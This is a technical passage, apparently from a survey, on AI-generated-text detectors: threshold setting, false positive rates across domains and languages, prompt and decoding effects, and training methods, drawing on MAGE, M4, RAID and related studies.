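With two human texts, the expected false positive rate is one in three. With 99, it is 1% on average, but a particular set of 99 may give a threshold that is noticeably too low. Checking a threshold takes more texts than setting it. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%, a user needs to test about 300 new human texts and get no false positives, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

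But controlling false positives doesn't require machine-written texts. Someone who wants to check essays at one school can set the threshold using that school's essays from before 2022, without guessing which generators current students use.

### The same test in 2026

Han, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MD-ProTector*, repeated the leave-one-domain-out test on MAGE with several training methods. Their baseline was a plain classifier built on a 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa. On the unseen domain, its human recall averaged 37.0% and its machine recall 98.9%, almost exactly what Longformer had scored three years earlier. They chose the classifier's threshold to maximise the average of the two recalls on validation texts from the nine training domains. That criterion weights both classes equally, so the surplus of machine text in MAGE's training data is unlikely to have caused the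 gap between the two recalls.

They also give results for each domain, including the share of machine texts that pass as human when the threshold is set so that 95% of that domain's human texts pass. The last column below is 100% minus that share, which is the machine recall at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Domain left out | Human recall | Machine recall | AUROC | Machine recall at 5% false positives |
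|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories (short stories) | 7.9% | 99.7% | 0.888 | 53.6% |
| XSum (BBC news) | 12.9% | 98.9% | 0.704 | 3.8% |
| TLDR (technology news) | 24.5% | 99.1% | 0.942 | 80.8% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia paragraphs) | 35.5% | 99.9% | 0.892 | 16.8% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 35.8% | 99.6% | 0.912 | 30.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 37.2% | 96.5% | 0.910 | 71.8% |
| SciXGen (scientific writing) | 40.4% | 98.9% | 0.937 | 75.8% |
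| WritingPrompts (Reddit stories) | 51.7% | 99.5% | 0.878 | 8.2% |
| ChangeMyView (Reddit debates) | 60.1% | 99.0% | 0.918 | 18.5% |
| ELI5 (Reddit explanations) | 64.5% | 98.4% | 0.949 | 77.9% |
| Average | 37.0% | 98.9% | 0.893 | 43.8% |

The three worst domains for human recall are the same three that Longformer misjudged most often, so the pattern doesn't depend on one encoder.

The classifier flags most human texts in both TLDR and XSum, which are both news. On TLDR, the main fault is the threshold, since the classifier would still catch 81% of machine texts with a threshold that limits false positives to 5%. With the same limit on XSum, it would catch only 4%, because too many human articles score higher than the machine ones for any threshold to separate them well.

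These figures also make the MAGE result less encouraging. With an AUROC around 0.9, the ranking is still good enough for someone who tolerates a false positive rate of 17%. At a rate of 5%, however, machine recall averages 44%, compared with 95% when all ten domains are in training. WritingPrompts has an AUROC of 0.88 but a machine recall of 8%, because a small group of human stories scores higher than nearly all the machine ones. Such a group has little effect on AUROC but can sharply reduce recall at a strict threshold.

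Human recall was highest on the three Reddit domains. When one of them was left out of training, the other two were still included, which suggests that training on a related domain helps a detector recognise human writing. It evidently doesn't always help, since training on XSum made little difference on TLDR, and vice versa.

### Which domains to collect

*C-ReD* tested which training domains transfer best to other domains in Chinese. Each detector was trained on human texts and one generator's texts from a single domain, then tested on all five domains with the same generator. The next table shows the average AUROC on the four domains not used in training, for RoBERTa detectors of two sizes.

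| Training domain | GPT-4o, base | GPT-4o, large | Qwen2.5, base | Qwen2.5, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 0.929 | 0.963 | 0.892 | 0.950 |
| News | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.736 | 0.909 |
| School compositions | 0.853 | 0.937 | 0.814 | 0.945 |
| Academic writing | 0.861 | 0.882 | 0.827 | 0.828 |
| Film reviews | 0.735 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.847 |

Questions and answers are the safest choice here, with the best average in three columns and the second best in the fourth. News is the best training domain for the base detector with GPT-4o and the worst with Qwen2.5, even though the human articles come from the same collection. A ranking of domains made with one generator may therefore not hold for another. The larger encoder does at least as well in every row and narrows the gap on news considerably.

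Some of these differences are probably noise. The large detector trained on Qwen2.5's academic writing reached an AUROC of only 0.744 on academic writing but 0.940 on news, which looks like a training run that went wrong. C-ReD reports only AUROC for this test, so we can't tell how often these detectors would mistake human writing for AI text. The English results suggest that this could happen often even where the AUROC is above 0.9.

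A domain's name can also be misleading. *C-ReD* trained detectors on its questions and answers, with text from seven generators, and tested them on the Chinese questions and answers in M4. The base detector's AUROC was 0.817 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.647 on davinci-003's. In the cross-domain test, base detectors trained on questions and answers had scored above 0.99 on film reviews from C-ReD itself. So they transferred better to a different genre in the same corpus than to the same genre in a different corpus. The generators, websites and cleaning also differed between the two corpora, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. ImBD, a detector that scores text with a language model, reached at least 0.98 on both generators' answers, so the texts were not inherently hard to tell apart.

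Developers have reason to collect human texts from the place where the detector will be used, because answers from one site are an imperfect substitute for answers from another.

### A new language

Most corpora outside English cover one kind of writing per language, so changing the language usually changes the domain too. Wang and colleagues tested this on M4 with XLM-R, a multilingual encoder. Each row gives the accuracy, in percent, of a detector trained on human and ChatGPT texts in one language, except the last, where the detector was trained on all seven languages.

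| Trained on | English | Chinese | Russian | Bulgarian | Indonesian | Urdu | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **98.6** | 97.5 | 76.6 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 57.7 | 96.5 |
| Chinese | 61.8 | **99.4** | 63.1 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 81.8 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 59.1 | 92.6 | **97.5** | 81.7 | 76.9 | 55.5 | 86.2 |
| Bulgarian | 83.8 | 87.8 | 83.7 | **96.9** | 92.6 | 64.9 | 88.3 |
| Indonesian | 65.9 | 59.9 | 62.6 | 67.6 | **98.4** | 50.6 | 54.6 |
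| Urdu | 50.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 50.1 | **99.9** | 50.5 |
| Arabic | 76.4 | 87.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 68.9 | 67.7 | **96.8** |
| All seven | 98.3 | 99.1 | 95.4 | 83.4 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 96.7 |

Detectors are at least 96.8% accurate when tested on the language they were trained on. When they are tested on a different language, accuracy falls below 60% in 12 of the 42 cases, and the detector trained on Urdu performs at chance on every other language.

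The English row suggests that domain matters here as well as language. M4's English texts include Wikipedia articles and Reddit answers but no news. The detector trained on them transfers almost perfectly to Arabic, where the texts are Wikipedia articles, and to Chinese, where they are answers to questions. It does much worse on the three languages whose texts are news and on the mixed Russian collection. But matching the genre isn't always enough, since the Indonesian and Urdu texts are both news and a detector trained on either language doesn't work on the other.

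A detector trained on all seven languages comes within about two points of the best single-language detector's accuracy on every language except Bulgarian, where it is 13.5 points less accurate. The same drop appears with davinci-003, so it's probably not an accident of one training run. One multilingual detector can therefore replace several single-language ones with little loss of accuracy in most languages, but for Bulgarian it's worth comparing it with a Bulgarian-only detector.

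Another part of the experiment suggests that pooling can help with a language outside the pool, which the last row doesn't show. M4 has davinci-003 texts in only four languages, so the pooled davinci-003 detector had no training data in Indonesian, Urdu or Arabic. Its accuracy on ChatGPT texts was 74.5% in Indonesian, 76.1% in Urdu and 93.3% in Arabic, while the four single-language detectors averaged 62.0%, 65.1% and 78.0%. Pooling clearly beat an arbitrary choice of training language, although the Chinese detector alone did better on Urdu, at 83.0%.

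In M4GT-Bench, Wang and colleagues trained XLM-R on all languages but one and tested it on the one left out. The false positive rates below are calculated from accuracy and machine-text recall, assuming balanced test sets, which the reported precision roughly confirms.

| Language left out | Accuracy | Machine recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 94.5% | 98.5% | 9% |
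| Urdu | 94.4% | 97.9% | 9% |
| Arabic | 92.2% | 97.4% | 13% |
| Italian | 83.5% | 100% | 33% |
| Chinese | 82.5% | 95.2% | 30% |
| German | 73.6% | 98.3% | 51% |
| English | 66.5% | 84.6% | 52% |
| Indonesian | 55.8% | 100% | 88% |
| Russian | 53.7% | 86.4% | 79% |
| Bulgarian | 52.7% | 100% | 94% |

As with MAGE's unseen domains, most of the errors are false alarms. The detector flags 94% of human texts in Bulgarian as AI-written and 9% in Urdu. Leaving Urdu out of training made no visible difference.

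Distance between languages explains little of the variation in this table. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results on Bulgarian and Russian to their being Slavic languages, distant from the rest of the training data. But each was in the training data when the other was left out, and Urdu, which had no close relative there, had the best results.

For Urdu, the detector trained on a pool of other languages beats every M4 detector trained on a single other language, the best of which scored 83.0%. For Indonesian, the detector trained on the pool scores 55.8%, while one trained on Bulgarian alone scored 92.6%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments use different mixtures of generators and texts, but it gives no reason to assume that training on more languages always improves transfer.

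Part of the problem may again be the threshold, but the M4GT-Bench test reports no AUROC, so we can't tell from its results. Han and colleagues ran a related test on a multilingual version of M4 built for a competition, with test texts in Arabic, German, Italian and English. Their plain classifier had a human recall of only 54.6%, but its AUROC was 0.958. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate would have removed most of the false alarms and still caught 81% of machine texts. This test was easier than one on new languages alone because it included English.

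### Fixing the false positive rate

When detectors can err in such different directions, comparing their accuracy at a default threshold says little. An alternative is to decide first how many false accusations are acceptable. For a chosen rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score that a share $\alpha$ of human texts exceeds,

$$\tau_\alpha = \min\{\tau : \text{share of human texts with } f(x) \ge \tau \text{ is at most } \alpha\},$$

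and the detector's result is its machine recall at $\tau_\alpha$.

Dugan and colleagues use this method in RAID with $\alpha = 5\%$, mainly because wrongly labelling a person's work as machine-generated does serious harm, and a comparison of detectors should hold that harm constant. Vendors can otherwise advertise a high detection rate without disclosing how many human texts they flag to reach it. On RAID's unaltered texts, the commercial detector Originality caught 85% of machine texts at this rate, Binoculars caught 80%, and the public RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT answers caught 45%.

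Some detectors can't reach a low false positive rate at any threshold. The lowest rate was 16.9% for ZeroGPT and 0.62% for Originality. This can happen when a detector gives many human texts its maximum score, because no threshold can then separate them from machine texts with the same score. Most of the detectors caught far fewer machine texts as the permitted false positive rate fell, and few were usable below 1%. Dugan and colleagues oppose any use of detectors for discipline or punishment under current evaluation standards.

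Fixing the false positive rate makes detectors comparable, but a detector that works on one kind of writing can still fail on another. In RAID, RADAR caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but 0.4% of its film reviews.

It also matters which human texts set the rate. If $h_d$ is the share of human texts that come from domain $d$, a single threshold $\tau$ gives an overall false positive rate of

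$$\text{FPR}(\tau) = \sum_d h_d\,\text{FPR}_d(\tau).$$

With two domains of equal size, an overall false positive rate of 5% can mean 5% in each, or 0% in one and 10% in the other. In the latter case, only people who write in the second domain are at risk of being falsely flagged, and the overall rate doesn't show this.

Sometimes no single threshold works, even for a detector that separates the classes perfectly within each domain. Suppose human news articles score between 0.1 and 0.3 and machine ones between 0.5 and 0.6, while human abstracts score between 0.7 and 0.8 and machine ones above 0.9. The AUROC is 1 in both domains, but any threshold low enough to catch even some of the machine-written news also flags every human abstract.

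The obvious solution is to set a separate threshold for each domain. According to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), the official RAID leaderboard does this, setting the false positive rate to exactly 5% within each domain. The paper notes that a deployed detector rarely has that advantage, because it requires labelled texts from every domain where people will use the detector. The leaderboard scores therefore measure performance with thresholds already adjusted to each domain.

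Their own study therefore adds a test with one fixed threshold. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large on 1.55 million texts, half of them written by humans, from RAID, MAGE, M4, HC3 Plus (an extension of HC3) and two datasets that include newer generators. They chose the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy on validation texts from the training sources and kept it fixed for testing. Balanced accuracy averaged 93.1% across HC3 Plus and MAGE.

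That is a good result for a single threshold over many kinds of writing, but it isn't evidence about new domains, because both corpora contributed to the training data. Balanced accuracy also doesn't determine the false positive rate. If the error rates on human and machine texts were equal, the detector would flag about 7% of human texts. On RAID, with a threshold for each domain, the same detector caught 99.0% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate and 96.6% at 1%. RAID was also in its training data, and these figures can't be compared directly with the 93.1%.

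Together with the MAGE tests, this shows fairly clearly that a single threshold can serve the domains in the training pool. For a domain outside the pool, a developer should expect more false positives and should measure them on human-written texts from that domain before acting on any flag.

### How often a flag is right

Even a known false positive rate doesn't tell a teacher or editor how far to trust a flag. That also depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are machine-generated in the first place. If this share is $\pi$, machine recall is $r$ and the false positive rate is $\alpha$, the probability that a flagged text is machine-generated is

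$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Take 1,000 texts, of which 100 are machine-generated, and a detector with 90% machine recall.

| False positive rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 17% | 90 | 153 | 37% |
| 40% | 90 | 360 | 20% |

The detector catches the same 90 machine-written texts in every row. At a false positive rate of 40%, four out of five people it flags wrote their own work.

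With the same base rate, 15% of the MAGE Longformer detector's flags on an unseen domain would be correct at its original threshold and 34% at the adjusted one, so about two in three would still be false after the adjustment.

A lower base rate makes a detector's flags less reliable. If only 1% of texts are machine-generated, a detector that catches 90% of them and has a 1% false positive rate flags 9 machine texts and about 10 human ones in every 1,000, so slightly fewer than half its flags are correct. A detector that works acceptably on a forum full of machine-generated posts can therefore work poorly in a class where almost everyone writes their own essays.

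One can also solve the formula for the false positive rate that a given purpose requires. For flags to be right with probability $p$,

$$\alpha = r \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If 10% of the texts are machine-written and the detector catches 90% of them, reaching a precision target of 95% requires a false positive rate $\alpha$ of about 0.5%. By the $1/(n+1)$ rule, setting a threshold for that rate takes roughly 190 human texts from the domain. Confirming the rate with 95% confidence takes nearly 600 more, and the detector must flag none of them.

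## Varying prompts and generation settings

A corpus can include a generator and still miss most of the ways that generator can write, because its text depends on the prompt and on the settings that control how it picks each word. If $c$ is a prompt and $\omega$ a choice of settings, the machine texts from source $s$ follow a mixture,

$$Q_s = \sum_{c,\omega} v_{c,\omega}\, Q_s(\,\cdot \mid c,\omega),$$

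where $v_{c,\omega}$ is the share of texts made with that combination. Most corpora use a few prompts and one setting, so nearly all of these weights are zero and training ignores those combinations, just as it ignores a missing generator.

*Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses "prompt-specific shortcut" for a feature that marks text generated from the corpus's prompts but not the generator's output in general. If every prompt asks for an encyclopedia article, formality could be such a shortcut. A new prompt, like a new generator, can cause a detector that relies on the shortcut to miss machine text, but it doesn't add false positives.

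### How much the instructions matter

In *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer questions under three prompts: a plain request, a request to answer like a user of Reddit or Quora, and a request to explain as if to a five-year-old. They then trained a RoBERTa detector on the answers from one prompt and tested it on each of the three.

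Detectors trained on the plain and Reddit-style answers reached F1 scores of only 0.64 and 0.79 on the answers for a five-year-old. The detector trained on the answers for a five-year-old scored 0.89 on the plain answers and 0.93 on the Reddit-style ones. All the detectors labelled nearly all human texts correctly, so these scores imply that the first two caught about 47% and 65% of the machine texts, and the third caught about 80% of the plain answers and 87% of the Reddit-style ones.

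Xu and colleagues found that detectors transfer well between prompts that produce similar text, as the plain and Reddit-style prompts do. They also found that training on more human-like machine text improves transfer to other prompts. They illustrate the second finding with a model in two dimensions, one for real evidence of machine authorship and one for irrelevant features such as length. Human texts are centred at the origin. ChatGPT's texts are centred at distance $d$, at least $C$ of which must lie along the authorship axis. The best boundary between the two groups is perpendicular to the line joining their centres. The angle $\varphi$ between that line and the authorship axis therefore determines how much the detector uses the irrelevant features, and it satisfies

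$$\cos\varphi \ge \frac{C}{d}.$$

The angle is at most 25° when $d = 1.1C$, but it can reach 71° when $d = 3C$. When machine text is very unlike human writing, more of the difference can consist of irrelevant features. A simpler explanation is that training on human-like machine text puts the boundary close to the human texts, so more of the other machine text falls on the correct side. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

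Length was one such irrelevant feature. When Xu and colleagues didn't specify a word count, ChatGPT's reviews were much longer than human ones, and a detector trained on them tended to label short ChatGPT reviews as human. Asking for 50, 100 or 200 words greatly reduced the problem.

Even ordinary requests about quality can have a large effect on detection. Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *How You Prompt Matters!*, added one of eleven constraints to an essay prompt, such as "Your essay must be logically organized." They tested existing detectors on 500 human and 500 machine essays for each version of the prompt. For comparison, they generated essays twelve times from the same prompt and once from each of twelve rewordings. The table shows the standard deviation of F1, in points, for the public HC3 detector and for ArguGPT, a RoBERTa detector trained on argumentative essays.

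| Essay generator and detector | Same prompt repeated | Prompt reworded | Constraint added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, HC3 detector | 1.0 | 4.1 | 12.8 |
| ChatGPT, ArguGPT | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4, HC3 detector | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4, ArguGPT | 1.1 | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| Davinci-002, HC3 detector | 1.1 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Davinci-002, ArguGPT | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The human essays were the same throughout, so the changes in F1 come from recall on the machine-written essays. Most constraints lowered F1, by up to 40.3 points, but two constraints account for more than 70% of the variance in the two cases with the largest spread. One asked for a professional-level vocabulary and the other for diverse word choices and sentence structures. Both directly change which words the generator uses. A developer therefore gains little from rewording a prompt and much more from asking for a different style.

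The constraints had little effect on Davinci-002, a GPT-3 model without instruction tuning. By GPT-4's assessment, Davinci-002 followed them in 49% of its essays, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 followed them in 87%. Koike and colleagues conclude that a generator's ability to follow instructions makes detection less consistent. The evidence is limited because it includes only one weak generator, but if they are right, varied prompts matter more for current models than for those in the older corpora.

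### Training on two prompts instead of one

Park and colleagues tested whether more varied prompts help. They retrained the HC3 detector on human and ChatGPT answers to Reddit questions. The ChatGPT answers came from a plain prompt, a prompt with added style instructions, or both. The table gives the average probability of human authorship, in percent, that each detector assigned to ChatGPT texts from three datasets (lower is better).

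| Machine texts used in retraining | Tested on plain-prompt texts | Tested on texts with style instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 9.5 | 28.4 |
| Plain prompt only | 1.7 | 26.1 |
| Style instructions only | 11.9 | 10.0 |
| Both | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Retraining on more plain answers barely helped with the styled texts. Training on texts from both prompts worked best on both kinds of text, and beat training on styled texts alone even when the test texts were styled.

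Part of this gain may come from class imbalance, because the detector trained on both prompts seems to have had twice as many machine texts as the others but the same number of human texts. That imbalance alone would halve the odds of "human" that it assigns to each text. But halving the odds can't lower a probability by more than half, so the averages of 26.1% and 10.0% would have stayed above 13% and 5%. The drop to 2.0% must therefore come partly from the additional texts, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their number from that of their variety.

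### Continuation prompts and topic prompts

Drayson and colleagues count 27,000 continuations among MAGE's 33,000 machine texts per domain before filtering, or 82%. Only OpenAI's models received topic prompts, so if a detector struggles with the resulting texts, researchers can't tell from MAGE whether the prompts or the models are the cause.

Continuation keeps the machine text close to the human text in subject and tone, at least at the start. The main shortcuts it gives a detector are in how the texts begin and end. If the developer removes the borrowed opening, machine texts can start mid-sentence, while human texts start at the beginning. Keeping the opening means that part of every "machine" text is human writing. A length limit can also cut continuations off before a natural end. Removing the same number of opening words from the human texts and cutting both classes to the same lengths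 would largely solve these problems.

A topic prompt leaves the opening, structure and length to the generator, which is closer to how people use chatbots. A detector can then learn the model's default way of answering, including habits that one more instruction would change. Chat models also tend to repeat the title in the prompt, and Dugan and colleagues told them not to in several of RAID's domains. Their "continuation-style" prompts for other models consist of a line announcing, for example, the full text of a BBC article with a given title, with no human-written opening to continue. Developers should therefore check what the prompts contain before comparing corpora by prompt type.

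*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (June 2026) compared the two approaches on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. It trained detectors on MAGE's version of this domain and tested them on another corpus, whose prompts asked for a direct response, then did the reverse. Detection depended heavily on whether the training and test texts came from the same generators, and seemed to depend less on the form of the prompt. This is consistent with the findings on constraints, because a prompt's effect depends on how much it changes the text, and a direct request and a continuation can both produce an ordinary debating post.

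Xia and colleagues isolated the effect of the prompt more cleanly by testing each detector on all six of their prompt types, with the same generator and dataset as in training. But their detectors' performance fell most when the domain changed, so a developer choosing between a new domain and another prompt type should usually add the domain.

### Prompts written to sound more human

A 2025 competition at the COLING conference provides a larger but less controlled comparison. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts that asked for more human-like text and less telltale formatting. In the multilingual part, the winning system's accuracy was 94.2% on the ordinary subset and 91.1% on the human-like one. The sixth-ranked system fell from 90.1% to 75.6%. But seven of the 25 ranked systems did better on the human-like subset,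 including one that rose from 71.5% to 79.9%.

Wang and colleagues take the declines as evidence that better prompts make detection harder. That may be true, but the two subsets, with 32,487 human-like and 17,017 ordinary items, are not matched versions of the same texts. The comparison doesn't break them down by language, domain or generator, or specify whether either includes human texts. If both contain only machine text, the accuracies are machine recall and class balance doesn't matter, but the subsets may still differ in language, domain or generator.

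Those differences could be large enough to explain the results. The winner's overall accuracy was 94.2% on Chinese and 67.1% on Russian. If the human-like subset had 11 percentage points more Russian and correspondingly less Chinese, that alone could produce the winner's three-point decline. The sixth-ranked system scored 95.1% on questions and answers and 59.8% on news, so a shift of 41 percentage points from questions and answers to news could produce its much larger drop. Estimating the causal effect of the prompt would require using both prompts on the same titles, with the same generator and language, as in the essay experiment by Koike and colleagues.

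### Decoding settings

At each step, a generator assigns a probability $p(y)$ to every possible next token $y$. Temperature $T$ changes these probabilities before the generator picks one:

$$p_T(y) \propto p(y)^{1/T}.$$

Suppose three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, these become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 1.3 they become 54%, 32% and 14%. Raising the temperature therefore makes unusual words more likely. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely.

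At RAID's fixed false positive rate of 5%, detectors did substantially better when the generator always took the most likely token than when it sampled at random. Adding a repetition penalty of 1.2 lowered recall on machine text by up to 38 points. On news, Binoculars detected every GPT-4 text generated with the most likely tokens but only 0.1% of Mistral texts sampled with a repetition penalty. Those two results come from different generators, so the gap can't be attributed to decoding alone.

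The penalty also complicates RAID's comparison of generators, because half of the open models' texts were generated with it and none of the commercial models' were. Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts and 45.2% of those from the base version of MPT, and the penalty may explain some of that gap. It can't be the only cause of such gaps, because Binoculars caught 97.6% of texts from the chat version of LLaMA 2, some of which were generated with the penalty.

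*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) avoids this problem by using a single generator, Llama-3.2-3B, with 37 settings. At every setting, the model generated a counterpart to each of 2,000 human texts from RAID. In the table below, lexical diversity is roughly how many words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive.

| Setting | Lexical diversity | Perplexity | AUROC of Binoculars |
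|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 95 | 14 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28 | 2.6 | 0.993 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70 | 11 | 0.945 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 685 | 612 | 0.020 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 70 | 10 | 0.973 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 428 | 108 | 0.071 |
| Repetition penalty 1.2 | 4,374 | 547 | 0.016 |

An AUROC near zero means that Binoculars separates the two classes but ranks them in the wrong order. It classifies surprising text as human, and these settings make the machine text more surprising than human writing. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold, for suspiciously high scores, would fix this. It wouldn't help Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker variant of DetectGPT, because a penalty of 1.05 makes its scores for the two classes overlap (AUROC 0.44).

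The worst failures matter less in practice than they appear to. Dubois and colleagues found that high temperatures and strong penalties often produce nonsense, which few people would submit as their own work. But Dugan and colleagues say that sampled text often sounds more human with a repetition penalty. The penalty may degrade text from larger generators less, but RAID's value of 1.2 produced very unnatural word statistics in the small Llama model.

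The accuracy of trained detectors also depends on the generation settings, but in their case this is simple to fix. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts from each setting and tested it on the others. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over groups of settings.

| Trained on | Temperature below 1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature above 1 | Repetition penalty | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
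| Temperature below 1 | 95 | 79 | 63 | 68 | 94 |
| Temperature 1 | 88 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 87 |
| Temperature above 1 | 52 | 61 | 95 | 88 | 52 |
| Repetition penalty | 57 | 70 | 98 | 96 | 57 |
| Top-p | 93 | 77 | 61 | 65 | 93 |
| Mixture of all settings | 96 | 95 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

Detectors trained on very predictable text miss much of the very unpredictable text, and vice versa. Of the settings in the table, plain sampling at temperature 1 is the best single one to train on. Training on the mixture works better still, but the mixture includes every setting in the test. Dubois and colleagues tested unseen settings more fairly by training a detector only on the settings with the most human-like word statistics. It averaged 94% over all 37 settings and did worst on the often nonsensical texts generated at temperatures of 1.2 (87%) and 1.3 (80%).

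Varying prompts and generation settings does not help a detector with unfamiliar human writing. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the human BBC articles in the test with news from other websites, the mixture detector's accuracy fell to 72%. If the test had equal numbers of human and machine texts, and the detector still caught about 96% of the machine texts, it wrongly flagged roughly half of the new human articles.

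### Designing the prompts

A developer can vary prompts and settings without generating more text. Suppose the budget allows 500 machine texts per source. The developer can choose four prompt types and three settings, then randomly assign one of the twelve combinations to each title. Each source then has about 125 texts per prompt type. Every generator that can follow instructions should get every prompt type. Otherwise, the prompt type can indicate which generator wrote a text, as it can in MAGE.

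The four prompt types should produce clearly different writing. A plain request, a casual persona, a request for advanced vocabulary and a continuation would be a reasonable start, while four rewordings of the plain request would add little. Requested lengths can come from the paired human texts, as in the essay prompts of Koike and colleagues. For generation settings, temperature 1 and two moderate alternatives cover most realistic text, and there is little reason to generate much text with settings that produce gibberish.

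For each text, the developer should store the full prompt, model version, temperature, sampling limits, length limit and any penalty. The record should include the penalty's name as well as its value, because the same number has different effects under different penalties. The repetition penalty in RAID rescales a token's score, while OpenAI's presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from it.

At least one prompt type should then stay out of training for every generator and domain, and its test texts should use titles that are absent from training. The developer sets the threshold on human texts, measures recall on machine texts of the missing type, and compares it with the recall of a detector trained on the same number of texts from all four types. Repeating this for each type shows which types the others can replace. With 125 test texts and a recall of 85%, the standard error is about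 3 points, so a test on a single source can detect a 15-point loss but not a 3-point one. Text deliberately altered to escape detection needs separate tests, since ordinary prompt variety only partly covers it.

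## Choosing a training method beyond pooling

After choosing a corpus, a developer can still change how the detector learns from it. Most alternatives to plain pooled fine-tuning keep the encoder and add a loss term, a second output or a new way of computing the score. Researchers often report large gains from these changes, but the size of a gain depends heavily on how well they tuned the plain detector used for comparison.

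### Balancing the pool

The easiest improvement is to change how often each text appears in training. The English training data of the COLING 2025 competition came from MAGE, M4GT-Bench and HC3, and about 63% of its 610,767 texts were machine-generated. *Team Unibuc* (Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu, 2025) trained the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small text generator adapted into a classifier. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 77.8% on the test set when trained on all the data, and 83.0% when enough machine texts were discarded to make the classes equal in size.

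Discarding a quarter of the data thus gained 5.2 points. Much of that gain may come from a change in the effective threshold. Equalising the classes divides the odds of "machine" by about 1.67, which in theory has the same effect as keeping all the data and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.63. Marchitan and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether the detector also got better at distinguishing human from machine texts. Even the balanced detector recognised only 74% of human texts, compared with 91% of machine texts.

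Equal totals also don't make each source balanced. HC3's share of the training data was 68% human and M4GT-Bench's was 32% human. If the discarded machine texts came evenly from all three corpora, HC3's human share rose to 78%. A detector can then lower its loss by learning what an HC3 question looks like and leaning toward "human" whenever it meets one. To prevent this, a developer can draw a source at random, then a class, then a text. With $S$ sources and $n_{s,y}$ texts of class $y$ in source $s$, each text comes up with probability

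$$\frac{1}{S}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n_{s,y}}.$$

Texts from small groups then repeat often. The version of RAID that Han and colleagues used for training has 8,571 human and 294,676 machine texts. If training drew equally from both classes, each human text would appear about 34 times as often as each machine text, and the detector might start to memorise the human ones.

The baseline for any method meant to improve on pooling should be a pooled detector trained with balanced sampling. Both detectors should use the same encoder and the same amount of training, and their thresholds should be set with equal care.

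### Extra heads that name the domain

Multi-task training trains the encoder on a second task alongside detection. *Advacheck at GenAI Detection Task 1* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that won the English part of the competition. It has one DeBERTa-v3-base encoder, whose summary of the text is the input to three small classifiers, or heads. The first head classifies the text as human or machine. The second predicts which part of HC3 the text comes from (five classes), and the third does the same for M4GT-Bench (six classes). Training therefore needs domain labels, which any pooled corpus already has.

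They first trained the heads for one pass through the data with the encoder frozen, then trained everything for another pass at a learning rate a hundred times lower. The detector doesn't use the two domain heads after training. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for different sets of heads.

| Domain heads | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 78.5 |
| HC3 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
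| M4GT-Bench | 91.7 | 81.1 |
| HC3 and M4GT-Bench, threshold 0.92 | 88.0 | 83.1 |
| HC3, M4GT-Bench and MAGE | 91.4 | 79.2 |

The submitted system, in the fourth row, beat the detector without domain heads by 4.6 points. It scored 81.6% without the raised threshold, so the heads account for about 3 points of the gain and the threshold for 1.5. If the other rows use the default threshold, a single HC3 head did better than the submitted system's two heads at that threshold. Adding a third head removed most of the benefit, and Gritsai and colleagues do not explain why.

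The development scores predicted the test scores poorly. They seem to come from a set whose human texts are all from RAID and whose machine texts are all from another collection, so a detector could score well by telling the two collections apart. A developer who chose the heads by these scores would have picked HC3 alone, which happens to be a good choice, but would also have preferred three heads to two.

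Gritsai and colleagues suggest that naming the domain as a second task helps detection by keeping the encoder from fitting noise, and they show that texts from the same domain cluster together after multi-task training. Knowing the domain may also help the detector more directly. In HC3, greater length points to ChatGPT in one domain and to people in another, so a detector that has identified the domain can use length correctly in both. On a text from a new domain, it will probably apply the rule of the known domain that seems most similar, which helps only if that rule also holds in the new domain.

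### Gradient reversal

The opposite idea is to stop the encoder from representing the source at all. Both approaches use the same parts: a detection head with loss $\ell_{\text{det}}$ and a source head with loss $\ell_{\text{src}}$. The source head always learns to name the source as well as it can. What differs is the loss that the encoder's parameters $\theta$ try to reduce,

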